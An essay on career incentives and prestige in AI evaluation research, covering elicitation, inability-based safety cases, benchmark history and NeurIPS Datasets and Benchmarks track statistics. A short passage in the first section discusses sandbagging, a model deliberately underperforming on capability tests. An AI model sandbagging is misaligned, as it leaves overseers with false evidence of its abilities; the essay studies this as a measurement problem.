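# Prestige and career incentives in AI evaluation research

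## What evaluation research is, and how one would know that it is undervalued

AI evaluation research is the study of how to find out what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave. Researchers write tests, run models on them and try to establish how much to trust the results. Companies use the results to compare models and decide whether to release them. Governments and outside safety groups use the results to judge how dangerous a model might be.

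Many researchers say that evaluation research earns less credit than other AI research, especially explaining how models work inside, theorising about how to make them safe, and inventing new ways to train them. If they are right, talented people may be passing over work that others badly need. But if people avoid evaluation for some other reason, more praise would change little.

### A laboratory with a decision to make

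A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to release a new model. Its staff worry that the model could help someone with technical training but no hacking experience break into a power grid's control systems. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through a similar case in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They call such a scenario a risk model and build it from a threat actor, a route to harm and a target.

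The laboratory can't test the model on a real grid, so it needs proxy tasks that it can run safely and that should predict how the model would perform on a real one. For hacking, Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Suppose the laboratory collects forty of these and the model solves three. If the laboratory then keeps the tasks and the scoring rule fixed, so that others can compare later models on them, it has made a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the classic machine learning benchmark as having a learning problem, a dataset split into training and test parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard.

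A score of three out of forty may be falsely reassuring if the staff gave the model only one attempt at each exercise and no way to run code. With a terminal, several attempts and some extra training on similar exercises, the same model might solve fifteen. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or training to bring out a model's best performance, so that a low score is not just the result of a weak attempt.

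The exercises may also be flawed. The scoring script might reject correct answers, the solutions might have been on the web when the laboratory gathered its training data, or the exercises might have little to do with power grids. Validation means checking that a test measures what it is meant to measure, and how precisely. Evaluation methodology is the study of how to build, run, validate and interpret such tests. In a job advertisement, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, lists the daily work as writing tasks, running experiments on how elicitation changes scores, running the evaluations and improving the software used to run them.

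Researchers may get more credit for making a benchmark than for validating one. A new benchmark has a name, and later papers that use it will cite it. Someone who spends as much time finding out that an existing benchmark is broken has less to show for it.

### Why a low score proves little by itself

If the laboratory releases the model because it failed the exercises, it is making an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing. Goemans and colleagues chose this form because it is the simplest, and they noted in 2024 that developers largely relied on it, openly or not. (The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would stop the model, or that the model could do harm but reliably would not.) One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it failed under the conditions tested, so an inability argument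 is only as good as the test and the elicitation behind it. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for a set of assumptions and I for the inference. Here M(F) is three out of forty, I is the claim that the model cannot help anyone attack a grid, and nearly all of the difficulty is in justifying A.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out what A has to contain. The laboratory must have thought of every relevant capability, and its tasks must cover them all. The tasks must be realistic enough to predict what the model does once released. The elicitation must bring the model close to its full ability, which is especially hard to establish if the model might be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) treats sandbagging as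 a pitfall for capability tests in general, since they all assume that the model is performing as well as it can.

The usual remedy is fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task done well. The standard argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) requires that the model fail the proxy tasks even after this training, and that the developer show the training reliably brings out what the model can do. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told 80,000 Hours that a model that learns the answers very quickly must in some sense have had them already. Distinguishing between surfacing an ability and teaching a new one is a separate research problem, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for it.

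The 2024 paper on scheming calls the science of elicitation "nascent" and adds that stronger elicitation often takes more resources. This problem will probably persist even if inability arguments fade as models cross dangerous thresholds, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts. In the scheming paper, the argument that safeguards would hold also depends on evidence of what the model can do at its best.

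### The fields that evaluation is compared with

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the specific parts and steps responsible. An interpretability researcher studying the laboratory's model might look for the computations it uses to find software flaws, or for internal signs that it recognises a test.

Alignment theory is conceptual or mathematical work on how people could make advanced AI pursue intended goals. One idea in this area is debate, in which copies of a model argue with each other until they narrow the dispute to a question small enough for a human to judge. Barnes worked on debate before METR.

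The borders are porous. Interpretability methods need validation too, and a probe of a model's internals can form part of an evaluation.

### Where a prestige discount would show

Prestige is the esteem that peers attach to a kind of work, apart from its pay and its practical use. A prestige discount here means that peers hold evaluation work in lower esteem than other work of equal quality and usefulness. If conferences reject more benchmark papers because more of them are careless, the higher rejection rate is not a prestige discount, since the papers are not of equal quality.

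The obvious way to measure esteem is to survey researchers. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) draws on answers from 3,510 professors at American universities, so large surveys of what academics value in a venue are feasible. We know of no survey that asks alignment researchers to rank their fields by esteem, though one may exist. Such a survey could find respondents, since *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on about 125 alignment researchers.

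The closest evidence is a survey of priorities. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. They rated areas from 1 to 5 for importance (whether solving the problem would significantly reduce severe harm) and tractability (whether about $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). Six of the top ten areas concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities. "Evaluation methodology and metrics" averaged 4.14 for importance and 4.2 for tractability, compared with 4.38 and 4 for "validating and applying interpretability methods".

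This rests on tiny samples, with three people rating tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and fourteen or fifteen rating methodology. Respondents also picked the categories they knew, so the people rating evaluation were largely those close to it. The questions were about importance, and a researcher can think a job is vital and still advise a student against it.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from the research organisation FAR AI, comes slightly closer to measuring esteem. Interviewees were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations (tests that use only a model's outputs) and governance, which would be surprising if evaluation research were heavily undervalued. But *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, a write-up of the interviews, describes them as a loose collection, not a representative sample.

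Failing a survey, one can infer esteem from what a profession rewards. Schlenker (2020), in *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics*, did this with 247,677 articles from about 140 journals, published between 1984 and 2016. He looked at which subfields took a larger share of the top departments, the most selective journals and the top prizes, and at how mathematicians moved between subfields. The rankings largely agreed, with abstract subjects such as algebraic geometry near the top and statistics near the bottom. Neither funding nor practical applications explained the order. AI safety has no comparable archive with neat subject codes, but his measures carry over, along with some that matter more in a field where companies do much of the hiring:

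- Acceptance of papers is the closest thing to a verdict by peers, and conferences produce it in bulk. It shows a discount only if one can compare papers of similar quality, which usually means reading the reviews for the reasons given.
- Citations show use. Schlenker found that the most prestigious subfields tended to have the fewest, so a benchmark with thousands of citations is quite compatible with a discount.
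- Awards are nearly pure esteem, but there are so few that two or three committee decisions can look like a trend.
- Hiring and promotion matter more to a career than any of the above, and they are hard to read. Way (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, analysed 2,659 tenure-track faculty in 205 departments and found that the relative prestige of the institutions and the candidate's productivity affected outcomes most directly. An evaluator who spends two years on one good test may lose out on productivity alone, without anyone looking down on evaluation.
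- High pay may mean that employers value the work, that few people can do it, or that it takes money to get anyone to do something unglamorous. Pay is a poor measure of esteem in either direction.
- Newcomers' choices are what the whole argument is about, and they reveal the least about motives. Employers have prestige as well as fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recalls that in the early 2010s organisations such as DeepMind offered people interested in alignment and interpretability more resources, time and prestige than universities could. Someone who joined may have been choosing the employer.

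Much of the evidence is testimony, which is weaker than any of these. In the interviews behind *More than Marketing?* (2024), benchmark developers said that others underestimated the difficulty of their work. One summed up his colleagues' attitude as "How hard can it be?" Another said that conferences will more likely than not reject a benchmark paper because it presents no method, and that such attitudes had led some students away from building benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) makes the same complaint about data work in general, which it contrasts with "more glamorous" modelling and theory, but it relies on a 2021 study. Barnes, who runs an evaluation organisation, called interpretability "somewhat overrated" given how much investment it receives, which is a judgement about resources.

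The remark about missing methods is the most useful of these because anyone can check it against reviews. The other remarks show that people who build tests feel undervalued. People in many fields feel that way, so one would want to ask interpretability researchers the same questions before giving this much weight.

### Other reasons to stay away

Suppose researchers do avoid evaluation. Several explanations have nothing to do with prestige, and they predict different things.

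Evaluation work can be tedious, since someone has to write hundreds of tasks, time humans on them and look for bugs in the scoring. If the tedium puts people off, more of them should enter the field when better software or paid contractors take over the dull parts, even if the credit stays the same. If they are put off by a prestige discount instead, they would still stay away, but would accept equally dull work in a field their peers admire.

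A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* attributes the appeal of interpretability to its traction, well-scoped projects and tight feedback loop, which most alignment research lacks. Evaluation research could help test this explanation because the speed of its feedback varies so much. A researcher can run a set of written questions in an afternoon, but *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* points out that a realistic test of whether a model can manipulate people needs human participants. If slow feedback is what puts newcomers off, they should choose the quick studies and avoid the slow ones, whereas if evaluation as such is undervalued, both kinds should be affected.

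If many people apply for each evaluation place in a training programme and most are rejected, the programme is short of mentors. If places go unfilled, the problem is that applicants prefer other work. This test is better at identifying the current problem than its original cause, because today's shortage of mentors may be the result of low esteem ten years ago.

Lack of model access is harder to assess. Interpretability generally needs the model's weights, while many evaluations only need the ability to send it questions, so access alone would seem to favour evaluation. But interpretability findings can be interesting even on a small open model, whereas a capability score isn't interesting if nobody worries about the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models. If access is the constraint, university researchers would be expected to take up evaluation soon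 after they get it, even if conferences and hiring committees don't change what they reward.

Test results also go out of date. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits that is no longer very informative because current methods score about 99.87% on it. Methods for validating tests should outlast any one test. If researchers dislike work that goes out of date, they should prefer validation to benchmark-making, whereas a general discount on evaluation research would reduce both.

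An idea from economics suggests instead that everybody may admire careful validation while hardly anybody does it. Holmström and Milgrom argued that rewards for measurable tasks divert effort from tasks that are hard to measure. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies this to science, arguing that researchers pursue acceptances and underinvest in difficult verification. Mayne describes a related incentive in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*. He thinks "scary demos" probably bring more talent and money into AI safety than they misdirect, although he argues that this leaves out other harms, such as lost credibility. One could separate such incentives from prestige by making validation countable, with its own prize or publication route, and seeing whether researchers do more of it while their opinion of it stays the same.

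Finally, people may doubt that evaluation is worth doing. A commenter on *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* questions whether any set of tests could show that a system definitely lacks an ability, whatever elicitation someone tries later. A researcher who believes that no tests could show this has a reason to work on something else. An award would not remove that reason, but a convincing advance in elicitation might. Asking the same people about both would separate doubt from low esteem, because evaluation is undervalued only if someone thinks it useful and still holds it in lower regard. Doubt can also exist without low esteem. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations have ended up helping AI corporations, but also calls them a "go-to project" for people who want to prevent extinction.

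## Before 2021: everyone used benchmarks, but few were rewarded for making them

Machine learning researchers usually decide which of two methods is better by running both on the same test. They took much of this habit from American speech recognition research of the 1980s. By 2020, most experimental papers at the large conferences relied on benchmarks that others had built, but hardly any accepted papers were about benchmarks.

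### The common task method

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of attracting money with "glamour" and deceit. He thought they built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything from the failures. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, Liberman (2010) recalls that most other American companies and academics then worked on very limited problems or stayed out of the field.

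Jelinek went to IBM in 1972 and kept working on the general problem. His group fixed the training data, test data and scoring formula in advance, then compared algorithms on them. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had whole research groups compete in the same way. Liberman calls this the "common task method". At first, Wayne seems to have mainly wanted to convince sceptics that DARPA wasn't paying for glamour again. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel back in kindergarten. But the tests made it easier for newcomers to enter the field, and small, steady gains on them helped justify decades of funding before there was a widely successful product.

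*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the many tedious tasks behind the first DARPA test. Texas Instruments recorded the speech. The National Bureau of Standards, where Pallett worked, specified the test sentences, and two contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and BBN, received them in late February. Ten speakers read ten sentences each to test systems meant to understand anybody, and four speakers read twenty-five each to test systems trained on one person's voice. The organisers had planned 1,200 recordings of each kind but decided that 100 would do, partly because the systems were slow.

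A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none. For scoring, "Hong Kong" was one word and "Bering Strait" was two. The rules also forbade contractors to tune their systems on the test material. But both contractors already had the full list of 2,200 sentences from which the test came, and Pallett notes that in some cases they had fitted their grammars (the rules that narrow down what a speaker might say) to that list. The first test in the series therefore had what evaluators would now call contamination.

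Donoho (2017), in *50 years of data science*, reduces the method to three ingredients: a public training dataset with the right label for each example, competitors who all try to use it to infer a rule for predicting labels, and a referee who automatically scores each rule on test data that the competitors can't see. He calls this arrangement, combined with a culture of prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

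### ImageNet and the late arrival of validation

The best-known descendant of these tests is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. In an annual contest built on it, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. A deep neural network won the 2012 contest by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to deep learning. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ImageNet supported improvements in models for nearly a decade. CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, appears in more than 15,000 papers.

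The essay also argues that nobody had good reason to expect this to work. Statisticians said to keep test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet for anyone to download. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) likewise observes that the people who collected the field's datasets followed no established theory.

Later tests of ImageNet's validity had mixed results. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size, and trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed the same. This supports using ImageNet to choose between two methods more than it supports quoting its scores as a measure of how well computers see. In the 2025 slides *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren adds that about 6% of ImageNet's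 labels are wrong, and that correcting labels can put a smaller network ahead of a larger one. The ranking of close competitors can therefore be unreliable too.

The field was lucky that ImageNet held up as well as it did. Thousands of papers had relied on it before anyone ran the ImageNot check, and researchers could publish without that check.

### The method gets the credit

A typical paper of this period used a benchmark to compare methods and presented the best-scoring method as its contribution. OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 won one of the best paper awards at NeurIPS 2020, the field's largest conference. Much of its evidence consisted of scores on more than two dozen existing language datasets, and it credited the makers of each dataset with a citation.

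This division of labour is reasonable if benchmarks are neutral, but *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to think they often aren't. The paper took scores for about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight tasks, and recalculated the rankings using only four tasks at a time. Depending on which of the 70 possible sets of four was used, any of six models could come first, so the people who chose the tasks had a good deal of influence over which model won. For the top three or top five places, almost 60 of the 70 sets gave different orders.

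Benchmarks also depend on methods for their success. Dehghani and colleagues note that some first appeared in papers about a method, as the Stanford Sentiment Treebank did in 2013. Others became popular after an influential paper used them to show a model's strengths. A test of whether models can match verbs to their subjects, for example, spread after researchers used it to show that older recurrent networks had an advantage over transformers, the design behind today's language models.

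Researchers who improve the comparison without offering a new method are rewarded even less. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) looked at research on recommender systems, which predict what people will like. Baselines are the established methods that new ones are compared with. The paper's main example was MovieLens 10M, a benchmark on which programs predict users' film ratings. The score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Lower is better.

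Over five years, papers at prestigious conferences had reported steady progress on this benchmark. They compared their methods with matrix factorisation, an older technique that describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts ratings from how well the lists match. Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for one version, Bayesian matrix factorisation. Rendle and colleagues set it up carefully and got 0.7633, compared with 0.7634 for the best new method. When they added refinements known for roughly a decade, the error fell to 0.7485, a further gain not much smaller than the new methods' gain between 2013 and 2017.

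The result shows that five years of published comparisons couldn't establish whether the new methods were better. It doesn't show that they were worse, because, as the paper concedes, they might improve with better tuning too. The papers making those comparisons had followed the accepted rules, and many reported statistically significant results. But a significance test only measures how much the results vary within one setup, and here the setup was wrong.

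Rendle and colleagues blame incentives. Reviewers judge papers by novelty, and good results from old methods are hard to publish, so researchers put little effort into getting them. The paper compares this with the Netflix Prize, a contest that ended in 2009 and rewarded the first team to cut the error of Netflix's own system by 10%. Contestants gained from any reduction in error, whether the idea was new or old. They kept returning to plain matrix factorisation, and its reported error fell from about 0.93 to about 0.90, though a small part of the drop comes from a difference in test sets. Even a drop of 0.01 was large in that contest, where the leading teams needed a year to gain about that much.

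I find this the most useful evidence from the period, because the work was about equally tedious in both cases but the reward was different. The comparison can't isolate the effect of esteem, though, because the contest offered prize money and a public leaderboard as well as a different rule for what counted. Skill also matters. Koren had invented some of the refinements during the Netflix contest, and Rendle had written the software that the paper used, so they knew better than the average author how to get good results from these methods.

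*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) offers some evidence of what the field rewarded. It annotated 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The merits these papers claimed most often were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. A benchmark paper can claim several of these, but it usually has no performance of its own to report. Because the sample includes only highly cited papers, it shows how successful researchers presented their work but doesn't show what reviewers rejected.

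Rogers and Augenstein's *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (2020) argues that reviewers in natural language processing (NLP) have to compare very different kinds of work, such as a new dataset and a new model, and fall back on shortcuts when they do. Resource papers, which contribute a dataset or test, meet the objection that describing a dataset isn't much of a scientific contribution. The benchmark developers interviewed for *More than Marketing?* in 2024 complained of nearly the same thing. Rogers and Augenstein were arguing for reform and did not count how often reviewers raise the objection.

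### What NeurIPS accepted

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reported that in recent years NeurIPS had accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on proposing new datasets, and only about ten a year that focused on systematically benchmarking algorithms across many datasets.

Vanschoren's slides give a more exact count of 4 dataset papers and 10 benchmark papers out of 1,903. The slides give the year as 2021, but the total is from the December 2020 conference. Yuan (2020), in *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List*, also gives 1,903 accepted papers for 2020, while the official fact sheet from NeurIPS (2020) gives 1,898. With either total, dataset and benchmark papers made up about 0.7% of the programme.

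That is a small share for work that so much of the rest depended on. But it is weaker evidence of low prestige than it looks, because it doesn't show how many such papers people submitted. If they submitted forty, NeurIPS accepted them at a higher rate than its overall 20%, whereas if they submitted four hundred, it rejected nearly all of them. The count also omits datasets introduced in methods papers and work published at other venues, such as the ImageNet paper, which appeared at a computer vision conference.

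Vanschoren and Yeung attribute the low numbers partly to procedure. NeurIPS required authors to be anonymous to reviewers, which is often impossible when a dataset is hosted on its makers' website. Its guidelines suited papers about algorithms and did not cover what reviewers need to check about a dataset, such as how its makers collected the data, whether it is biased and whether it will remain available. In his slides, Vanschoren claims that most good work had previously failed on practical grounds of this kind alone.

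The announcement also says that evaluations on less familiar, real-world datasets are harder to publish and are "consequently devalued". If the publication rules caused the low esteem, changing them might be enough to raise it. Vanschoren and Yeung had a reason to favour this explanation, because they were founding a separate track with different rules.

In 2020, none of NeurIPS's three best paper awards went to a dataset or benchmark paper, and neither did its award for an older paper that had stood the test of time. These results add almost no evidence about how such work was rewarded, because three papers drawn at random from the programme would have included one of those fourteen papers only about 2% of the time.

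### Fifty-three practitioners on "data work"

The most often quoted source on this subject is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Google who interviewed 53 people for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. All of them were applying AI in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as cancer diagnosis, road safety, lending and poaching prevention. Twenty-three were in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the United States and 14 were in East or West Africa. Just over half worked at startups, 16 at large companies and nine in academia. The researchers recruited them through developer groups, mailing lists, personal contacts and earlier interviewees, so the sample doesn't represent AI practitioners in general.

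The title quotes someone working on healthcare in India. Interviewees said that working on models brought prestige and promotion. Papers about models gathered citations, which helped people compete for AI jobs and research residencies. Employers found it hard to track the care that someone put into data, and rarely rewarded it. Many interviewees described data work as slow and invisible.

They also gave other reasons for neglecting data. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data, particularly in poorer markets, and deadlines were short. University courses had taught people to build models on small, clean datasets, but not how to collect or repair data. Some people may therefore have avoided data work because they hadn't learned how to do it, without looking down on it.

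The paper's best-known statistic is that 92% of interviewees had experienced at least one "data cascade", a chain of bad effects that starts with a problem in the data and builds up over time, often out of sight. In one example, a team trained an eye disease detection system on clean images, and it failed in use because of specks of dust. In another, a model sent wildlife patrols to the wrong places because its data was missing most past poaching attacks. About 45% of interviewees reported two or more cascades in a project.

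These figures come from interviews and measure how common the failures were, not how many of them came from low esteem for data work. A table in the paper also lists "conflicting reward systems" as a cause of cascades for 32.1% of interviewees. That isn't a direct measure of the incentive problem either, because it mostly concerns the nurses, farmers and patrollers who collected the data. They had other duties and often received little or nothing extra for the additional work. One Indian health worker had stopped collecting good data because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month either way.

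The study applies to capability evaluation only by analogy, because the interviewees were mostly gathering data to train and run particular products and were not asked about building tests for general-purpose models. The analogy also fits validating benchmarks better than making them, since people who make benchmarks at least get cited. Someone who finds that a tenth of a benchmark's answers are wrong is more like the person who noticed the dust.

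The analogy is close in how people measure success. Sambasivan and colleagues found that practitioners judged their projects by the model's accuracy on held-back data, which measures how well the model fits the dataset, but not how well the dataset represents the world. A team's model could score perfectly on poaching records that left out most of the poaching. Benchmark scores also don't measure how well the benchmark represents the world, and a researcher who wants to publish a high score has little reason to check.

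### The benchmark makers who became famous

Some people did become famous for building or promoting tests. Liberman ranks Jelinek's efforts to spread competitive evaluation above his technical contributions, and even above his part in persuading the field to adopt statistical methods. *Emerging trends* (Church, 2017), a tribute to Wayne, credits him with reviving the funding of speech and language research by insisting on evaluation. Fei-Fei Li is one of the best-known computer scientists alive, largely because of ImageNet. These cases are hard to reconcile with a general contempt for evaluation.

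It is less clear that their peers honoured them for the tests themselves. Jelinek also built some of the most important methods that his tests compared. Wayne managed a research budget, so his influence didn't depend on getting papers about tests accepted. Liberman defends competitive evaluation mainly on the grounds that it let many small improvements add up until speech recognition and machine translation were usable. He also had a stake in it, because he founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes shared language data.

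ImageNet is the hardest case to interpret. Its paper won the 2019 Longuet-Higgins Prize, which goes to computer vision papers from ten years earlier that have had a lasting influence. By then deep learning had transformed the field, with ImageNet as its proving ground. I doubt the paper would have won if no method had made a dramatic leap on the dataset in 2012, even though the dataset would have been just as well built.

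Peers honour methods, like benchmarks, for what others do with them. The NeurIPS 2020 award for an older paper went to a 2011 method for speeding up training that many people had since adopted. But a method can also win an award in the year it appears, as GPT-3 did, based on scores that its own authors report. A benchmark's makers have to wait for somebody else to do something impressive with it. The wait matters little to an established professor, but a doctoral student may be looking for a job before it ends.

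## 2021 to 2025: NeurIPS gives benchmark papers a track of their own

In 2021 NeurIPS opened a separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks, with its own reviewers and rules. Its founders, Vanschoren and Yeung, blamed the low standing of such work partly on the conference's own publication rules. They also pointed out that a high score on one of a few famous datasets helped a paper get accepted, so researchers kept using those datasets.

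The track's founders relied on an existing form of credit, the NeurIPS paper. In his slides, Vanschoren calls this "new (old) incentives". He also mentions altmetrics, which count things like downloads and online mentions, but calls them difficult. People hiring in machine learning already knew what a NeurIPS paper was worth, but it was less clear that they would value one from the new track as highly.

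### Review rules for datasets

Because the makers of a hosted dataset can rarely stay anonymous, the track in 2021 required single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are. Thomas, Ghadiyaram and Vanschoren made single-blind review optional in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Datasets & Benchmarks Track*, so that authors could stay anonymous if reviewers could still do their job. Under single-blind review, reviewers who see a famous laboratory's name may go easier on its paper.

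Besides a paper, NeurIPS required dataset makers to document how they had collected the data and its intended use. They also had to give reviewers a link to the dataset, choose a licence, accept responsibility for any violation of rights, and explain how they would host and maintain it. Benchmark makers had to supply the data, code and scoring procedure so that others could easily reproduce all the results.

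None of this checks whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. The 2021 rules listed impact, originality, novelty, relevance, documentation, access and ethics for reviewers to consider. They emphasized reproducibility for benchmarks, but a badly designed test can still be reproducible. If forty hacking exercises have nothing to do with power grids, everyone who runs them will get the same score, but it won't measure skill at hacking power grids.

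The rules seem to have changed what authors reported. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 dataset papers published in the track from 2021 to 2023 with papers in data journals. About 65% of the track's papers documented limits on how far their data would generalise, compared with 8% in the journals, and 58% documented social concerns, compared with 12%. The journals serve other sciences, so their authors may have had different habits regardless of the rules. Stating that a dataset has limits is also much easier than measuring them.

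Promises to maintain datasets worked less well. According to Vanschoren's slides, quite a few of the track's datasets and benchmarks are no longer accessible. For 2025, NeurIPS required authors to have their data and code available at submission, with a machine-readable description in the Croissant format. The organisers could reject a paper without review if reviewers could not access the material. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues explain in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that reviewers had lacked a reliable way to judge datasets, whereas the main track had standards that everyone accepted.

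These rules don't suit some capability evaluations well. Evaluators have reason to keep some tasks secret, because later models could train on published ones. NeurIPS let authors hold back a private set for this purpose, but the public part had to be the main contribution, so a team whose best work was a secret set of tasks couldn't get full credit for it.

### Was it easier to get in?

Vanschoren and Yeung, in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, reported that the track accepted 174 of 484 submissions in its first year, or 36%. Synced (2021) reported that the main track accepted 2,344 of 9,122, or 26%. A later NeurIPS fact sheet gives 2,334 acceptances, a negligible difference. The official main-track figures for 2022 conflict, so the table uses the unofficial tally in Paper Copilot's *neurips 2022 statistics*.

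| Year | Track: accepted / submitted | Track rate | Main track: accepted / submitted | Main rate | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 174 / 484 | 36.0% | 2,334 / 9,122 | 25.6% | Vanschoren and Yeung; NeurIPS |
| 2022 | 163 / 447 | 36.5% | 2,671 / 10,411 | 25.7% | NeurIPS; Paper Copilot |
| 2023 | 322 / 987 | 32.6% | 3,218 / 12,343 | 26.1% | NeurIPS |
| 2024 | 460 / 1,820 | 25.3% | 4,037 / 15,671 | 25.8% | NeurIPS |
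| 2025 | not stated / 1,995 | not stated | 5,290 / 21,575 | 24.5% | NeurIPS; NeurIPS |

At the main track's acceptance rate, the new track would have accepted about 124 papers in 2021, fifty fewer than it did. Reviewers may have been more lenient, or the early submissions may have been unusually good. If Vanschoren is right that NeurIPS had been turning away good datasets on practical grounds, their makers would have had strong papers ready. The review process may also have helped, since authors in 2021 could revise a rejected paper and try again in a second round a few weeks later. The 2022 track had only one round, but NeurIPS gave authors longer to respond to reviews and thought this had substantially improved many papers.

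Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers on whether they saw the track as an easier way to publish at NeurIPS, but the organisers acted as if they were worried about it. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) describes two years of effort to align the track's standards with the main track's, partly to protect the reputation of NeurIPS papers. In 2024 the two tracks' acceptance rates were half a percentage point apart. At its 2022 rate, the benchmarks track would have accepted about 660 papers in 2024 instead of 460.

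Equal rates don't establish equal standards, but they do make it harder to dismiss a track paper by pointing at the acceptance rate.

If authors were looking for an easier route, the 36% acceptance rate in 2021 should have attracted more submissions in 2022, but submissions fell by 8%. (NeurIPS later described submissions as doubling every year until 2024, which overlooks this fall.) They then rose by 121% in 2023 and 84% in 2024. After the acceptance rate dropped to 25%, growth slowed to just under 10% in 2025, while the main track grew by 38%. The Datasets and Benchmarks share of all submissions to the two tracks rose from 5% in 2021 to 10.4% in 2024, then fell to 8.5% in 2025.

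That fall is consistent with some authors having come for the better odds. But the strict hosting rules were introduced in the same year and may also have deterred people, so the 2025 figures can't separate the two effects.

### Separate proceedings and separate prizes

In the first year, NeurIPS published the track's papers in a separate volume, the *Proceedings of the Neural Information Processing Systems Track on Datasets and Benchmarks*, so anyone reading a list of publications could tell them from ordinary NeurIPS papers. From 2022, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*, the papers appeared in the main proceedings with a note identifying their track. Organisers also mixed them with main-track papers in the poster sessions and marked them with stickers.

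The move to a joint volume may have mattered to authors. In its 2022 call, NeurIPS still promised separate volumes, and it announced the joint volume only after choosing that year's papers, so 2023 was the first year authors could know about it when they submitted. Submissions to the benchmark track more than doubled that year, while main-track submissions grew by 19%. This is only weak evidence that authors cared about where their work would appear, because ChatGPT had come out in late 2022 and many people suddenly wanted to test language models.

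In his slides, Vanschoren writes of reviewing that datasets and benchmarks "can't be 2nd order citizens". He wanted the track's bar to be as high as the main track's, and he says this was the hardest part because the reviewers had less experience. By 2022, he and his fellow chairs were already calling the track prestigious and "first-class work on par with algorithms work". In the same announcement, they wrote that people still often undervalue work on datasets and benchmarks. Both statements could be true, but after only a year, calling the track prestigious was closer to advertising.

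The track also had its own prizes until 2024. In 2021 two of its 174 papers won one, compared with six of 2,334 in the main track. In 2023, when each track gave two top prizes, a track paper was about ten times as likely to win one as a main-track paper, and in 2024 it was about four times as likely. More prizes per paper should help evaluation researchers if others consider the prizes equivalent. But in 2024 a separate committee, which included Vanschoren, chose the track's winner. A prize chosen this way reflects what dataset specialists admire much more than what the rest of the field thinks of datasets.

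In 2025, NeurIPS announced four best papers and three runners-up in a single list. *Artificial Hivemind*, one of the four best papers, came from the Datasets and Benchmarks track and examines how similar language models' open-ended answers are. If the track's papers competed directly with the rest, this award is a stronger sign of esteem than any of the earlier prizes. But NeurIPS may have reserved a place for the track, in which case little changed except how the awards were announced.

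There is hardly any public evidence of how hiring and tenure committees count these papers. The University of Mannheim's *Two Papers accepted for NeuRIPS 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* promotes a department's two papers by citing the conference's A* rating, the highest in the CORE ranking of computing conferences, and an acceptance rate of 25%. (The papers seem to be from 2024, despite the title, because the notice places the conference in Vancouver.) The department evidently thought the conference's rank applied to the track. A committee choosing between two candidates might not, because it has no reason to present their papers in the best light, as a department does with its own.

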